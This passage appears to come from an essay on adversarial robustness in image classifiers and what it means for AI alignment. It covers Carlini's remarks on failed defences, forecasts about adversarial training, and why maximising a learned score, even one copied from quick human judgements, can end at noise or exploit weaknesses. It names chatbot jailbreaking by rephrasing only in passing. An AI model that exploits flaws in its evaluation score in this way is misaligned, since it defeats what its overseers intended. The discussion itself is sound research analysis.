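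The record of defences is less encouraging. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine-learning systems, said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers and still "had a very hard time coming up with actually effective defenses" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Carlini stresses that this was an easy version of the problem, because the goal was only to give an altered image its original label and errors were trivial to find. Chatbots are harder to defend because there are countless ways to rephrase a forbidden question.

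Neither forecast has clearly failed. Adversarial training has improved much with larger networks and more data, as Christiano expected. But the best CIFAR-10 network still makes many mistakes under attack, and the fitted trend levels off well short of perfect accuracy. Several companies now say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, so Yudkowsky's prediction has held so far, at least for image classifiers.

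Success with images might not carry over to judgements of value. A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubts that a slightly altered situation can safely keep its rating the way a slightly altered image keeps its label, and adds that asking people to rate each new situation would be slow and expensive. Another reader notes that a tiny change to a business plan can occasionally turn success into failure. Developers would also have to decide which changes an attacker may make, and a system that searches for the best possible future has no natural limit like the 8/255 bound on pixel changes in images.

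### Recognising dogs and designing them

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's concept of a dog is adequate for recognising dogs in natural images but not as a target for optimisation. The network can find the dogs in a family album, and it could probably also pick out a very dog-like photograph, because every candidate would be natural. If someone used it to design the most dog-like image possible, the result would be noise.

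The off-manifold reply is therefore much weaker when someone intends to maximise a network's score. If the network only sorts photographs, a lack of evidence about static may excuse its errors there, but it doesn't make maximising the score any safer, because the search can still end at static.

Human judgement may not be a perfect target either, since Gaziv and colleagues could often change which animal people saw at a glance. A network that copied people's quick judgements exactly would have the same weakness, and a search could exploit it. People can look again, zoom in or ask where a picture came from, but a score based only on first impressions leaves that out.
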